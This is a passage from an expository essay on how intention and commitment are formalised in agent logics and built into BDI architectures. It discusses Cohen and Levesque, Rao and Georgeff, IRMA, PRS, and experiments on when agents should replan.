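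If an intention is a goal that persists, it follows most directly that an agent will try again after failing. If the robot drops the valve on the way, notices, and still believes that it can deliver one, the goal remains in force. Realism ensures that the robot considers success possible. Realism also provides a kind of filter. If the robot believes that its trolley can't get both the valve to the bench and a motor to the yard by eleven, then no chosen history contains both deliveries, and the robot can't have both as goals. This is close to Bratman's strong consistency. However, a system that scored every option before discarding the conflicting one would also satisfy the formulas, and it would have no filter in Bratman's sense.

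The definition accounts least well for the search for means. It commits the robot to having carried out some sequence of actions, but not to working one out by any particular time. The robot could stand in the corridor all morning and still have its goal. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps an achievement goal for ever, but that assumption sets no deadline, so the definition doesn't ensure means-end coherence.

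### The dentist

Cohen and Levesque's test case for side effects is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes it will hurt, but doesn't intend to be in pain. Ordinary goals in their logic fail this test. The tooth gets filled in every history the patient has chosen. He chooses only from histories he considers possible, and the filling hurts in all of those, so every chosen history includes pain and pain is a goal too.

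The persistence condition is supposed to avoid the conclusion that a patient who intends to have a tooth filled also intends the pain he expects. Suppose that on the way to the dentist he hears of an anaesthetic and no longer believes that the filling will hurt. He drops the goal of being in pain, though he believes neither that he has been in pain nor that he never will be. The goal was therefore not persistent, so under this definition he never intended the pain.

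Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this works only if the patient's belief changes at some point. Creel's table of what follows from a persistent goal appears to contradict them, since it shows that a persistent goal does not in general extend to its side effects, even if the agent always believes in the connection. Both can be right, because the goal fails to extend to the side effect in some cases but not in others. It fails to extend if, for example, the dentist has closed for good and the patient gives up the filling while pain remains possible. But if the visit goes as expected, the patient believes throughout that the filling will hurt and knows that he isn't in pain yet, and then it hurts. He had the goal of pain until he believed he had achieved it, which is what a persistent goal requires. Requiring him to act as well doesn't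 help, because he also expects his own action, sitting down in the chair, to lead to the pain.

If two patients arrive in the same state of mind and the dentist offers the anaesthetic to only one of them, then under the definition the one who was not offered it intended to be in pain. This is hard to accept. The obvious repair is to ask what the patient *would* do if he learned of an anaesthetic. That would be close to Bratman's test, but the formulas cover only what the agent actually goes on to do.

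Researchers have continued to struggle with this in later logics of intention. In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue that an agent can intend one thing without intending another that it knows to be equivalent. In their example, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50 per cent chance of losing them with it. By agreeing to the treatment, he intends to save his teeth with a 50 per cent chance, but he doesn't intend to lose them with a 50 per cent chance. They explain the difference by control, since the patient can lower the risk but can't change the risk that remains. In their logic, an agent can intend only what bears on the practical question it is trying to answer, and one of two equivalent statements can bear on that question when the other doesn't. Cohen and Levesque's account of persistent goals doesn't allow this distinction,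 because an agent with a persistent goal for p also has one for anything logically equivalent to p.

### When the agent is sure it will succeed

In 1982 Drew McDermott described a puzzle about Little Nell, who is tied to a railway track. Dudley plans to untie her before the train comes and is sure that the plan will work, so he believes that she will be safe. If he keeps plans only for problems that he expects to remain unsolved, he drops this one, and the train runs her over. Any planner that stores the predicted success of its plan as a plain fact about the future could make this mistake.

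A persistent goal avoids the Little Nell problem because Dudley may give up the goal when he believes that Nell *is* safe, but not merely because he believes that she *will be*. Rao and Georgeff avoid the problem differently. Their agent believes that it will succeed if it acts as it intends, but it can also work out that it may fail if it doesn't, so it can't treat its expected success as a reason to stop.

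But realism creates the opposite problem, which Rao and Georgeff call overcommitment. Before dawn, the robot believes that the sun is not up and that it will rise. By realism, the sunrise is also in all the robot's chosen histories, so the robot has an achievement goal that the sun should rise. It normally keeps this goal until it believes the sun has risen, which makes the goal persistent. The requirement that the agent act ought to stop this goal from being an intention, but *Individual and Collective Intentionality* (Herzig and Lorini, 2009) shows that it doesn't always. Suppose someone has breakfast just before sunrise, expecting the sun to be up when they finish, and it is. The definition, roughly stated, then implies that they intended the sunrise, because it doesn't require the action to *cause* the result.

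Under the revised definition, an agent intends p if it has an achievement goal that p and believes that other agents, including nature, will not bring p about on their own. Nobody intends the sunrise, for example, because people believe the sun will rise whatever they do. The revision also changes the achievement goal, so that the agent aims to reach a state in which it believes p. The original definition allowed a goal such as "the valve is on the bench and I don't believe it is", which the agent could never believe it had achieved.

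With this change, they can prove persistence instead of writing it into the definition. They assume that an agent doesn't forget its choices when an event it had allowed for happens. So after any such event, the agent either believes p or still has the goal, and only an event that its choices had excluded can make it revise the goal. The agent's present state and a rule for how that state changes therefore determine whether it will keep the goal. This avoids the problem with the two robots. It also fits a planner better, because one can look for the rule in the planner's software.

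The clause about other agents may be too strong, though. Someone who swims out to a drowning child while believing that the lifeguard will get there anyway surely intends to save the child. The original definition has a similar fault, because an agent can intend a result and ask somebody else to produce it. Herzig and Lorini credit this objection to Sadek. In *C&L intention revisited*, Herzig and Longin (2004) had already argued that both the original definition and a variant by Sadek and Bretier are too strong, and proposed a weaker one.

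### Joe's trip to Mars

Singh (1991) argues in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* that persistence is the wrong way to understand commitment. Joe intends to go to Mars, then realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. Giving up would be sensible, but he has not got to Mars and does not believe that getting there is impossible. Making the goal relative to a reason doesn't help if his reason was to be in the history books as a pioneer, because he still wants that.

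Singh objects that letting Joe give up when the trip becomes too costly would reduce the rule to "intend something for as long as it is useful". This is trivially true of a rational agent, and an agent that checks at every moment whether its intention is still useful gains nothing from having it. The formula also allows a better q for Joe, such as "the training is bearable", but it doesn't restrict q at all. If q can be "this is still the best option", a system that reranks its options every second has a persistent goal relative to q, however often it changes course.

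Singh instead measures commitment by how much effort the agent is prepared to spend. When the agent deliberates, it sets its commitment equal to the benefit it expects, and each action towards the goal uses up some of that commitment. Suppose the repair robot gives the valve a commitment of 10. Going to the storeroom uses 4, and trying the annexe uses another 4. The only remaining option is a trip to the supplier, which needs 5, but the robot has only 2 left, so it has to deliberate again. Until then, it doesn't have to reconsider. On this account, an agent should never be more committed to a means than to the end it serves, so Joe can give up on Mars and look for another way to become famous.

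Singh added three more technical objections in 1992, which Creel sets out. One concerns a theorem in the original theory. Suppose Singh has a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, stand on top of Mount Everest. By assumption, Singh can't keep the goal forever, and he can drop it only if he comes to believe that Kohl is on the summit or never will be. Suppose also that he never comes to believe that Kohl will never be there, and that he is never wrong when he believes Kohl is there. Then he must at some point correctly believe that Kohl is on the summit, so Kohl reaches it, although neither of them has done anything to bring this about.

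The other two concern actions. The first is that an achievement goal has to be something the agent believes false, so an agent can't intend to repeat what it has just done. For example, a robot that has rung a bell can't intend to ring it again. The second is that an agent with several intentions has to know in advance how all their steps will fit together, which conflicts with Bratman's view that plans are partial.

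In an article with the same title as the thesis, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger amend the definitions to answer all three. They add the assumption that agents don't put off acting forever, so Kohl can't get up the mountain unless somebody acts. They also define an intention to act as a commitment to the action together with its outcome. A woodcutter can then intend one stroke after another, because each should cut deeper than the last. Finally, they separate a weak intention, which requires no complete plan, from a strong one, in which the agent believes it is about to carry out a plan that will succeed. An agent can have many weak intentions at once and fill in the steps as it goes along. The amended theory therefore allows partial plans, but Creel and colleagues accept that some of the side-effect problem remains.

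### Intention as a basic state

Rao and Georgeff stop reducing intention to other states and treat it as basic, alongside belief and goal. They also replace the single-line histories with trees. For the delivery van, one tree has the drawbridge up and another has it down, because the van doesn't know which is the case. Each tree branches at the depot into the bridge, the tunnel and the ring road, because the van chooses its route. Adopting a goal cuts a tree down to the branches the agent wants, and forming an intention cuts it further, to the branches the agent has committed to following.

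Every tree that the agent believes possible must contain a goal tree, but there can be further goal trees that match nothing it believes. In one of these, the dentist fills the tooth painlessly. Pain is then not in every goal tree, so it is not a goal, however firmly the patient expects it. This is the right result for pain, but the same reasoning applies to necessary means. Even if the patient believes that he can't have the filling without opening his mouth, there can be a goal tree in which the dentist fills the tooth while the patient's mouth is shut. The logic therefore doesn't require him to intend to open it. It avoids treating side effects as goals by giving up part of means-end coherence. An agent in this logic also intends every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it intends, so the logic would not satisfy Khaitovich and Özgün.

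Because Rao and Georgeff separate intention from persistence, they can treat persistence as a policy. They describe three commitment strategies, which differ in what allows an agent to give up an intention. The strategies apply to the repair robot as follows.

| Strategy | The robot keeps its intention until | If the last valve is gone | If the order is cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | it can't admit this | it keeps going |
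| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes it can | it gives up | it keeps going |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | it gives up | it gives up if it drops the goal |

Under another axiom, agents believe that they can achieve whatever they intend, so as long as the blind robot intends to get a valve, it must believe that it can, even if the valve is gone. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and they prove that a blindly committed agent will therefore eventually believe that it has succeeded. A designer would hardly want that in a robot, but the theorem shows what can go wrong if an agent's commitments control its beliefs.

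Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent corresponds to a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true, and an agent with relativised goals corresponds to an open-minded agent. Rao and Georgeff don't say when an agent should reconsider its intentions, and they leave how agents form intentions for later work.

### Keeping the goal or keeping the plan?

When the report about the drawbridge came in, the delivery van switched from the bridge to the tunnel to save a minute. Suppose that its model and evaluator give it beliefs and goals. The van then intended to deliver the parcel by Cohen and Levesque's definition, because it kept that goal when it changed route, and the definition for states of affairs requires only some sequence of actions, not a particular one. But by the same definition it never intended to cross the bridge, because it gave up that goal without believing that it had crossed or that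 it never could. The only way to avoid this verdict is to make the goal relative to the bridge being the best route, but then every top-ranked plan counts as intended and persistence adds nothing to the ranking.

So the definition requires a planner to keep to a particular plan only if the plan's own actions are what the planner is supposed to intend. *Towards Responsible AI* adopts a looser form of the same idea, using a number it calls an intention quotient. An agent is committed to a goal if this number stays high from some point on, and falls sharply only when the agent believes that it has reached the goal or that the goal is out of reach. A system that changes its route every minute could also meet this condition. Rao and Georgeff's strategies can apply to either ends or means, and they are particularly interested in an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about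 the means it has chosen.

Other theorists put the commitment in the planned actions. Yoav Shoham proposed a database view of intention in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), and van Zee, Doder and colleagues developed this view into a full logic in *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020). Their paper begins with a household robot, Bobby, which sets out to buy beer, turns back to clean the house, and is then sent to clear snow off a car. Bobby may never have dropped a goal, since each new order could be added to the others. The next version of the robot leaves everything to the last moment and reaches the shop after closing time. A later version agrees at noon to clean the house, which takes three hours, and misses the shopping it should have done at two. Persistent goals don't prevent these failures because they don't specify when to act.

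On the database view, an intention is a pair (a, t) of an action and a time to do it. A planner decides what to do and enters the pairs in a database, which has to keep them consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs. If Bobby intends to buy food at two, the database adds the belief that there will be food afterwards, and Bobby can plan dinner on that basis. Van Zee and colleagues call this a *weak belief* because it depends on the intention and is dropped with it. This would prevent the mistake made by Little Nell's rescuer, since he couldn't drop the plan and still count on her being saved.

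The database treats the conditions for an action as assumptions, so Bobby doesn't have to believe that it will have enough money for the food, but it must not believe that it won't. Van Zee and colleagues say that this is weaker than Bratman's means-end coherence. In their example of what can go wrong, Bobby has enough money for food or cleaning equipment but not both. It may still intend to buy food first and equipment two steps later, if it could rob a bank in between. If there is no other way to carry out both intentions, the database can imply that Bobby will rob the bank.

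Conflicts also work differently than in Bratman's theory. Ruth, the traveller with a flight on Sunday, ruled out the limousine because she had already planned to meet her friend. In the logic of van Zee and colleagues, the planner has already decided on the new intention, and the database has to make room for it without changing the agent's beliefs, though it can delete older intentions. Any resistance to reconsideration therefore has to come from the planner. If the van's planner ranks the routes again without consulting the database entry "enter the tunnel at 10:05", the entry doesn't affect where the van goes. But if the clinic has used that entry to arrange for a porter to meet the van at 10:20, and the planner takes the arrangement into account, saving a minute by going over the bridge may no longer be worth it.

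## How do belief-desire-intention programs build commitment in?

A list of intended actions affects what a machine does only if the program uses the list. In the 1988 design by Bratman and colleagues, the program checks its adopted plans for gaps that need filling, and it checks new options against those plans before spending time comparing the options. Programmers call this kind of design a BDI architecture because it stores beliefs, desires and intentions separately. The 1988 version later became known as IRMA, short for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture.

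The design combines two lines of research that each addressed half of the problem. Planning programs of the time searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a given goal, and their designers assumed that the world would not change until the programs had finished. Decision theorists explained how to weigh a given set of alternatives, but did not count the time that weighing takes. A robot has to both find and weigh its alternatives while the world changes around it.

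### A robot brings the wrong part

The architecture has a fourth store, the *plan library*, which holds recipes. A recipe records that certain actions would have a certain result under certain conditions, so the library is really part of the robot's beliefs. The store for intentions holds the plans the robot has adopted.

Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has adopted a partial plan to fix a terminal's faulty display. The *means-end reasoner* proposes ways to complete partial plans. It may run at any time and must run once a plan is about to become means-end incoherent. Here it proposes replacing the picture tube, because tubes often burn out. Rosie adopts the proposal and sets off with a new tube.

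At the terminal, Rosie finds that the contrast is off. The *opportunity analyser*, which proposes options when the robot perceives a change, proposes turning the contrast up. This option fails the *compatibility filter* because Rosie already intends to fix the display by replacing the tube. With no other check, Rosie would put a new tube into a terminal that didn't need one. But a *filter override* simultaneously checks the option against a set of conditions under which an option deserves attention despite the conflict. A much cheaper repair presumably meets one of them. The *deliberation process* then weighs the new option against the old intention. Rosie drops the intention to replace the tube and adopts the intention to turn up the contrast, while keeping the larger intention to fix the display.

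Filtering saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberating. Bratman and colleagues suggest a filter that checks only for overlaps in time and place with actions the robot already intends, which a computer can do quickly. They accept that a filter this simple will make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets some conflicting options through, and a "clogged" one blocks some that don't conflict.

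### When is it worth thinking again?

Bratman and colleagues call Rosie *cautious* when it reconsiders an intention because of a conflicting option, and *bold* when it goes ahead without reconsidering. Either can be a mistake, since deliberation takes time that Rosie could spend on the next repair. They set out the possible situations in a table and illustrate them with different versions of Rosie's visit.

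| Situation | What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | The contrast is off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Caution pays |
| 1b | The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | Caution wastes effort |
| 2 | The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | Caution wastes effort |
| 3 | There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Goes ahead | Boldness pays |
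| 4a | The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | Goes ahead | Boldness costs something |
| 4b | The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would hold up important work | Goes ahead | Boldness pays |

A fifth situation covers options that pass the filter, which go straight to deliberation.

Situation 1b is the least obvious. Suppose repairing the old tube would save six minutes over replacing it, but Rosie needs ten minutes to work this out. Rosie then makes the better choice but finishes four minutes later than if it had not thought about it. In 4b, Rosie uses the worse tube, although it would have chosen the better one if it had compared them. Bratman and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in the design, because the benefit of the better tube would not have outweighed the effort of comparing the tubes and switching.

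No override could keep Rosie out of all the bad situations. To reconsider only when that would lead to a worthwhile change, Rosie would already have to know what deliberation would conclude, and could then take the new option without deliberating. So the designer must choose which mistakes to risk. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, even though it will sometimes waste time on a tube that is nearly worn out. If one new tube is about as good as another, Rosie should ignore the spare. Bratman and colleagues also suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own thresholds for reconsidering, raising them if too much of its deliberation leaves its plans unchanged.

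They left open what the override's conditions should be. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, finds that most later work either ignored this question or replaced it with a slightly different one. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in a respect the agent can assess with almost no computation, which for Rosie could be the price of the parts. Cariani also accepts that a separate filter is unnecessary where deliberation takes little computation. The delivery van ranks three routes with a few multiplications, so a filter would save it almost none. Any reason for the van to keep to its route would have to come from somewhere else, such as the porter waiting at the clinic.

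### The loop inside running programs

The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) was the first implemented BDI architecture, according to *Planning Agents*. In 1996 Anand Rao published AgentSpeak, a language in which a programmer writes an agent's beliefs and recipes and leaves the rest to a standard interpreter. *Planning in BDI agents* (Meneguzzi and De Silva, 2013) describes a generic control loop based on PRS and on Jason, an interpreter for a version of AgentSpeak. A slightly simplified version of the loop follows.

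```
repeat:
    add new events from the sensors to the event queue
    update the beliefs to match the events
    take the next event from the queue
    find the recipes that this event triggers
        and whose conditions hold, given the beliefs
    if there are any:
        pick one
        put its steps on top of the intention that raised the event,
            or start a new intention if none did
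    otherwise:
        treat the intention that raised the event as failed
    choose an intention and take its top step
        if the step is an action, perform it
        if the step is a subgoal, add it to the event queue
    delete the intention if it has no steps left
```

In Meneguzzi and De Silva's example, an agent is at home, has a car and receives the goal of moving to the office. Its recipe for moving has two steps, packing its bags and travelling. The loop stores these steps as a stack, with the next step on top, and this stack is the intention. Once the agent has packed, the top step is the subgoal of travelling to the office, which goes into the event queue. The library has three recipes for travelling. The agent can drive if it has a car, cycle if it has a bicycle, or walk in any case. It has no bicycle, so the loop picks between driving and walking and puts the chosen step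 on the same stack. Before this choice, the stack holds a partial plan in Bratman's sense, because the agent is committed to travelling but has not settled how.

After choosing to drive, the loop doesn't compare driving with walking again. *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems* (Ingrand and Georgeff, 1990) describes this as a deliberate default in PRS. The system doesn't reconsider its chosen means unless they have failed, even if better ones become available. The basic loop therefore drops an intention only when the intention has no steps left or has failed.

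When a recipe fails, a traditional BDI agent concludes by default that it can't achieve the goal. If the car won't start, it gives up on getting to the office. Newer interpreters, including Jason, can try other recipes until one works or none is left, so the agent walks instead. The programmer has to write the rules for trying alternatives into the library.

The loop also treats reaching the end of a recipe as success. An agent that drives to the firm's old address will delete the intention and stay there. Some later languages avoid this by letting the programmer specify the result separately from the recipe. The agent repeats the recipe until it believes it has reached the result, and gives up if a specified failure condition becomes true. This is close to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, except that the programmer chooses the failure condition.

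In place of a separate filter override, PRS lets the programmer write *metalevel* recipes, which work like ordinary recipes but act on the system's own beliefs, goals and intentions. One might run when a goal has failed, to decide whether another attempt is worthwhile, and another might run when several recipes fit the same event. In each cycle, PRS adds a belief about which recipes currently apply. That belief can trigger metalevel recipes, which can trigger further ones, until nothing new applies. PRS then picks at random from the last set it found. Ingrand and Georgeff point out that a PRS agent is cautious if its metalevel recipes run often and bold if they seldom run. A programmer can therefore change how committed the agent is without changing the interpreter.

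### When the plan comes from a search

Unlike the van's planner, a classic BDI program predicts very little. It looks for a recipe that fits the present situation and starts on it. Meneguzzi and De Silva give the example of an agent that books a holiday by choosing the cheapest flight. The flight lands at a remote airport, the taxi from there is expensive, and the agent can no longer afford a hotel. Each choice fitted the agent's beliefs at the time. Looking ahead would have prevented the problem, and it matters most when steps use up something scarce or can't be undone.

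A search-based planner needs a description of what each action requires and which facts it makes true or false. Starting from the present state, a simple planner tries an action whose requirements hold, works out the new state and continues from there. It backs up when it gets stuck and stops when it reaches a state in which the goal is true. Propice-plan, a 1999 system, adds such a planner to an extended version of PRS. Its programmers state the expected effects of every recipe so that the planner can treat a whole recipe as a single action. The system first simulates the recipes that apply and looks for one predicted to run without failing. If it finds none, the planner searches for a new sequence of actions. The loop then stores that sequence as an intention, with a check at the front that its conditions still hold.

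In Propice-plan, then, search produces the plan, and the commitment comes from the BDI loop. If the van worked this way, its search would pass the bridge route to the loop, which would store it. The later report about the drawbridge would not make the van reconsider the route unless the programmer had added a metalevel recipe for doing so or made the report count as a failure.

Language models can also supply plans or carry out other steps in the loop. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which developers write the recipes in a restricted form of natural language. A model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another then checks whether a recipe's conditions follow from the agent's beliefs. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends letting generative models draft plans while the surrounding program's explicit rules determine which drafts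 to adopt, perhaps after human approval, and when to reconsider. Although this is a recommendation to engineers rather than an experimental result, it affects who or what could be said to intend the plan. The commitment would be in the surrounding program, so an engineer could replace the language model without removing the commitment. If anything here has an intention, it is the whole agent.

Many developers leave out the separate stores. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, survey the combined designs and criticise *eliminativism*, a term they take from Ricci and colleagues for the tendency to treat beliefs, goals and intentions as unnecessary parts of a design because the learned model already performs well. They object mainly that this is poor software engineering. Leaving out the stores also makes intention harder to find,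 because no part of the program was written to hold it.

### What if the store had another name?

Arguably, BDI programs have intentions because their code explicitly implements several of the roles that intentions play in Bratman's theory. In the generic loop, the stack controls what the agent does, keeps it to the means it has chosen and makes it look for further means when it needs them. Rao and Georgeff (1995) report that some decision theorists and planning researchers doubted whether an agent needed all three attitudes. A related doubt is that intentions may just be combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani replies that this hardly matters to a designer, since intentions and mere desires have different roles in the architecture either way.

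A decade before PRS, Drew McDermott, who later devised the puzzle about Little Nell, warned against reading too much into such programs. His *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". Someone who does this, he wrote, is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" (quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, 2021). He suggested calling the main loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something (quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023).

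We can do the same with an intention store. Suppose that in one program G0034 is a line of text showing the current task on a screen, and the code for choosing actions never reads it. If we erase the line, the program does exactly what it would have done anyway, so "intention" would only be a label for it. In the generic BDI loop, if we erase G0034 while the agent is packing, it never leaves for the office. If we write a different list of steps into G0034, the agent carries those out instead. The store affects what the agent does, whatever we call it.

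Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, make a similar distinction with a four-level scale. Programs at the lowest level merely have something called an intention. Those at the second level store an explicit record of their intentions, and at the third, a definite trigger makes that record change what happens. At the highest level, experience also changes the rule that governs this effect. Fan and Lan reviewed dozens of recent systems and found none that combined persistent intentions, reconsideration and the ability to change methods during a run. The grades are their own, and they do not claim that independent coders would agree on them.

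The erasing test is still too easy to pass. A printer passes it, because it keeps each job in a queue until the job is printed, and erasing the queue changes what it prints. Most programs pass too, because they keep track of their unfinished steps on a stack. The BDI agent differs in how it responds when circumstances change. If the car breaks down, an agent with the right rules finds another way to the same office, while a printer that runs out of paper waits. A better test changes the agent's situation and checks whether the store leads it to find new means to the same end.

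McDermott's warning also applies to the belief store. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, retells his example of a program that links the word HAPPINESS to the word STATE-OF-MIND and contains nothing else about either. An entry such as "has a car" would be just as empty if a programmer typed it in and nothing ever changed it. It is more plausibly about a car if the sensors add it when the car is there and remove it when the car is gone. Without some such connection, it is hard to see how the agent's intention could be about driving anywhere.

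Even with good sensors, the generic loop lacks one of the roles of intention that matter most to Bratman, because it checks recipes against the event and the agent's beliefs but not against the agent's other intentions. If one event calls for the agent to be at the office at nine and another for it to be at the airport at nine, the agent can build two stacks and take steps from each in turn. Meneguzzi and De Silva warn that one intention's steps can undo the conditions that another depends on, and the basic loop leaves it to the programmer to prevent this. Rosie's compatibility filter would have detected the conflict before the robot adopted the second trip. For Bratman, the demand for consistency is part of having plans, so an agent running only the basic loop has a weaker claim than Rosie to intend either trip.

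## When does keeping to a plan beat replanning at every step?

Rosie's repairs illustrate why an agent with limited time might do better by seldom reconsidering its plans, but they don't show that it does. To test this, researchers built a simulated world in which they could vary how committed a robot was to its plans and count the points it scored.

### Holes that open and close

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, describe a grid on which a simulated robot pushes tiles into holes. Holes open and close while the robot works, and each is worth a certain number of points. The robot follows the IRMA design. In one version, as Cariani explains, it deliberates by rating each hole h according to its score per unit of distance:

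LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + Σ 2 × dist(h, t))

The robot rates a hole by dividing its points by a sum of distances, which is the robot's distance from the hole plus twice the hole's distance from each tile needed to fill it. Suppose the robot is heading for a 12-point hole four steps away, and the one tile it needs is four steps from the hole. That hole rates 12 / (4 + 8) = 1. Then a 6-point hole opens one step away, with the tile it needs one step from it, and rates 6 / (1 + 2) = 2. The robot would switch if it deliberated. But its filter override compares only points, and lets a new hole through to deliberation only if it is worth more than the current one by some margin v, which the experimenter sets. If v is zero, the robot never compares the two ratings and continues to the 12-point hole. The robot deliberates about every new hole only when v is set far below zero.

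A year later, in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff simplified the game so that the robot only had to walk to a hole to fill it. They measured effectiveness as the robot's score divided by the maximum possible. They also replaced the filter with a schedule for replanning. A cautious robot replanned after every step, another after every four steps, and a bold robot only at the end of its plan.

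If planning is slow, how often the robot replans greatly affects when it arrives. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and the robot stands still for four units whenever it plans. The bold robot, which plans only once, arrives after 4 + 10 = 14 units. The robot that replans every four steps makes three plans and arrives after 22. The cautious robot, which replans at every step, arrives after 50, and the hole may well have closed by then.

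Kinny and Georgeff's bold robots did best when the planning time was four. Their lead shrank as planning time fell and the world changed faster, and Cariani reports that cautious robots did best in worlds that changed very fast. A bold robot that also replanned whenever its target hole closed beat the more cautious ones throughout. This robot resembles Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack brought back the filter and made the game harder, because the original gave the robot little to deliberate about. The robot now had to keep itself fuelled, and it scored more for tiles whose shape matched the hole. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment in worlds of 11 different speeds, with 51 runs of each combination. More committed robots tended to score higher. The advantage of the most committed robot over the least committed one grew as the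 world sped up, peaked, and then shrank, but never became a disadvantage. It was smaller in the slowest world because the robots had few new options to filter out and plenty of time to consider them, and it shrank in the fastest because both robots missed nearly everything.

### When is a second look worth its cost?

Let c be the time it takes to reconsider a plan, q the probability that doing so would change the plan, and g the average time saved if it does, after subtracting the cost of switching. Reconsidering pays on average if

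q × g > c

Suppose that one traffic report in five would change the delivery van's route, and that each change saves six minutes. Replanning after every report then saves an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 minutes of driving per report. If the van has to pull over for two minutes to replan, it should keep to its route, even though that route will sometimes be slower. If replanning takes one second, it should replan after every report.

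In his 1992 article on the stability of intention, Bratman draws the same distinction without the numbers. In his example, someone arrives at the theatre and finds that tickets cost more than expected, or learns on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. Reconsidering is troublesome partly because people build other plans around an intention, so dropping the theatre may mean rearranging dinner too.

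*Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) uses a simpler standard, on which an agent reconsiders optimally if it deliberates exactly when doing so will change its intentions. This standard leaves out c, so the van would stop for two minutes to save one.

Even the simpler standard is hard to meet, as their example shows. Milou, a simulated robot in a food factory, has to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B. It finds the main door of A closed, and the only other way in is through a cluttered corridor. It deliberates and decides to visit B first. When it comes back, the door is still closed, so it deliberates again, finds no alternative and takes the corridor. By the definition, Milou should have skipped the second deliberation but, like Rosie, it couldn't have known this in advance.

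A real agent therefore has to guess, and Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* gives a Tileworld robot a rule for doing so. The robot divides its average distance from all the squares on the grid by the number of holes it estimates have opened since it last deliberated. If its target is closer than the result, it keeps going. For example, if the target is 6 steps away and the average distance is 12, the robot keeps going when it estimates one new hole (12 / 1 = 12) but reconsiders when it estimates three (12 / 3 = 4).

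This adaptive robot beat both the bold and the cautious ones at every speed when planning took no time. When planning took four units of time, it scored about as well as the bold robot but moved less. Cariani objects that the rule ignores other relevant factors, such as how many points the new holes are worth. He also doubts that comparing two rough distances counts as reasoning about reasoning.

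Schut and Wooldridge also found that the adaptive robot became *less* committed as planning got slower. They measured commitment as (k − 1)/(n − 1), where k is the number of steps the robot takes from an n-step plan before replanning. They attribute the result to more holes opening and closing during a long planning session, so that the new plan goes out of date sooner. In the van calculation, slower planning raises q as well as c. But the robot's rule has no term for planning time, which probably contributes to the result. A rule that penalized each planning session might have made the robot more committed.

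### What if planning is nearly free?

If commitment is useful only because thinking takes time, a faster planner has less reason for it. When reconsidering a plan takes almost no time, almost any chance of improving it makes reconsidering worthwhile. But Cariani doubts that deliberation is this quick in most planning. For example, planning includes choosing when to change the subject in a conversation, and he thinks computing power alone won't settle that choice.

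A recent experiment seems at first to confirm the argument. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated pusher move a T-shaped block onto a target, using a learned model to predict the block's motion. Planning time did not count against the planner. It completed an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, but only 16.8 when it replanned every four steps.

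However, a planner that replans four times as often also does about four times as much searching. Zhang and colleagues gave the slower schedule roughly the same total computation by letting it refine each plan through eight rounds of search instead of two. It then succeeded on 34.2 tasks, which differs from 33.7 by well under the margin of error. Letting it consider more candidates in each round did not close the gap between the two schedules. So much of the benefit of frequent replanning came from the additional searching, and a planner that used the same computation on fewer plans could keep each one for four steps with little apparent loss of success.

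They also tested rules that replanned on a signal, such as the block straying from its predicted path. None clearly succeeded more often than a control that replanned at the times when the same rule had triggered on a different task. This differs from Kinny and Georgeff's result with the robot that detected when its target hole closed. A closed hole makes the rest of the plan worthless, but a block that has drifted slightly may still be heading the right way.

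For agents that plan with language models, computation is still scarce. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) explains that each request to replan includes a growing record of observations, failures and messages, so replanning gets slower as the task goes on. Designers reduce the number of requests by having agents replan only when there is a sign of trouble. In *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robots that asked for a new plan only when their progress reports showed a need for one averaged between 0.2 and 2 requests per task, while checking every five steps took between 57 and 110.

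### Thinking again can do harm

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested how planning frequency affects a language model's performance. Their two main test environments, a Minecraft-like game called Crafter and a search through a partly hidden graph, pause while the agent plans. They prompted a large model to write a new plan at every step, every two steps, every four steps and so on. It did best at intermediate frequencies. In the graph search, the agent that planned at every step doubled back more than any other.

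Their analysis adds a third cost to those of computation and delay:

C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q)

Here f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans, and k is a constant. The cost is zero when plans are perfect, and when they are poor it grows the more often the agent plans. Paglieri and colleagues didn't measure this cost directly, but treat the doubling back as indirect evidence of it. They allow that frequent planning may also have contributed by filling the context with text that distracts the model.

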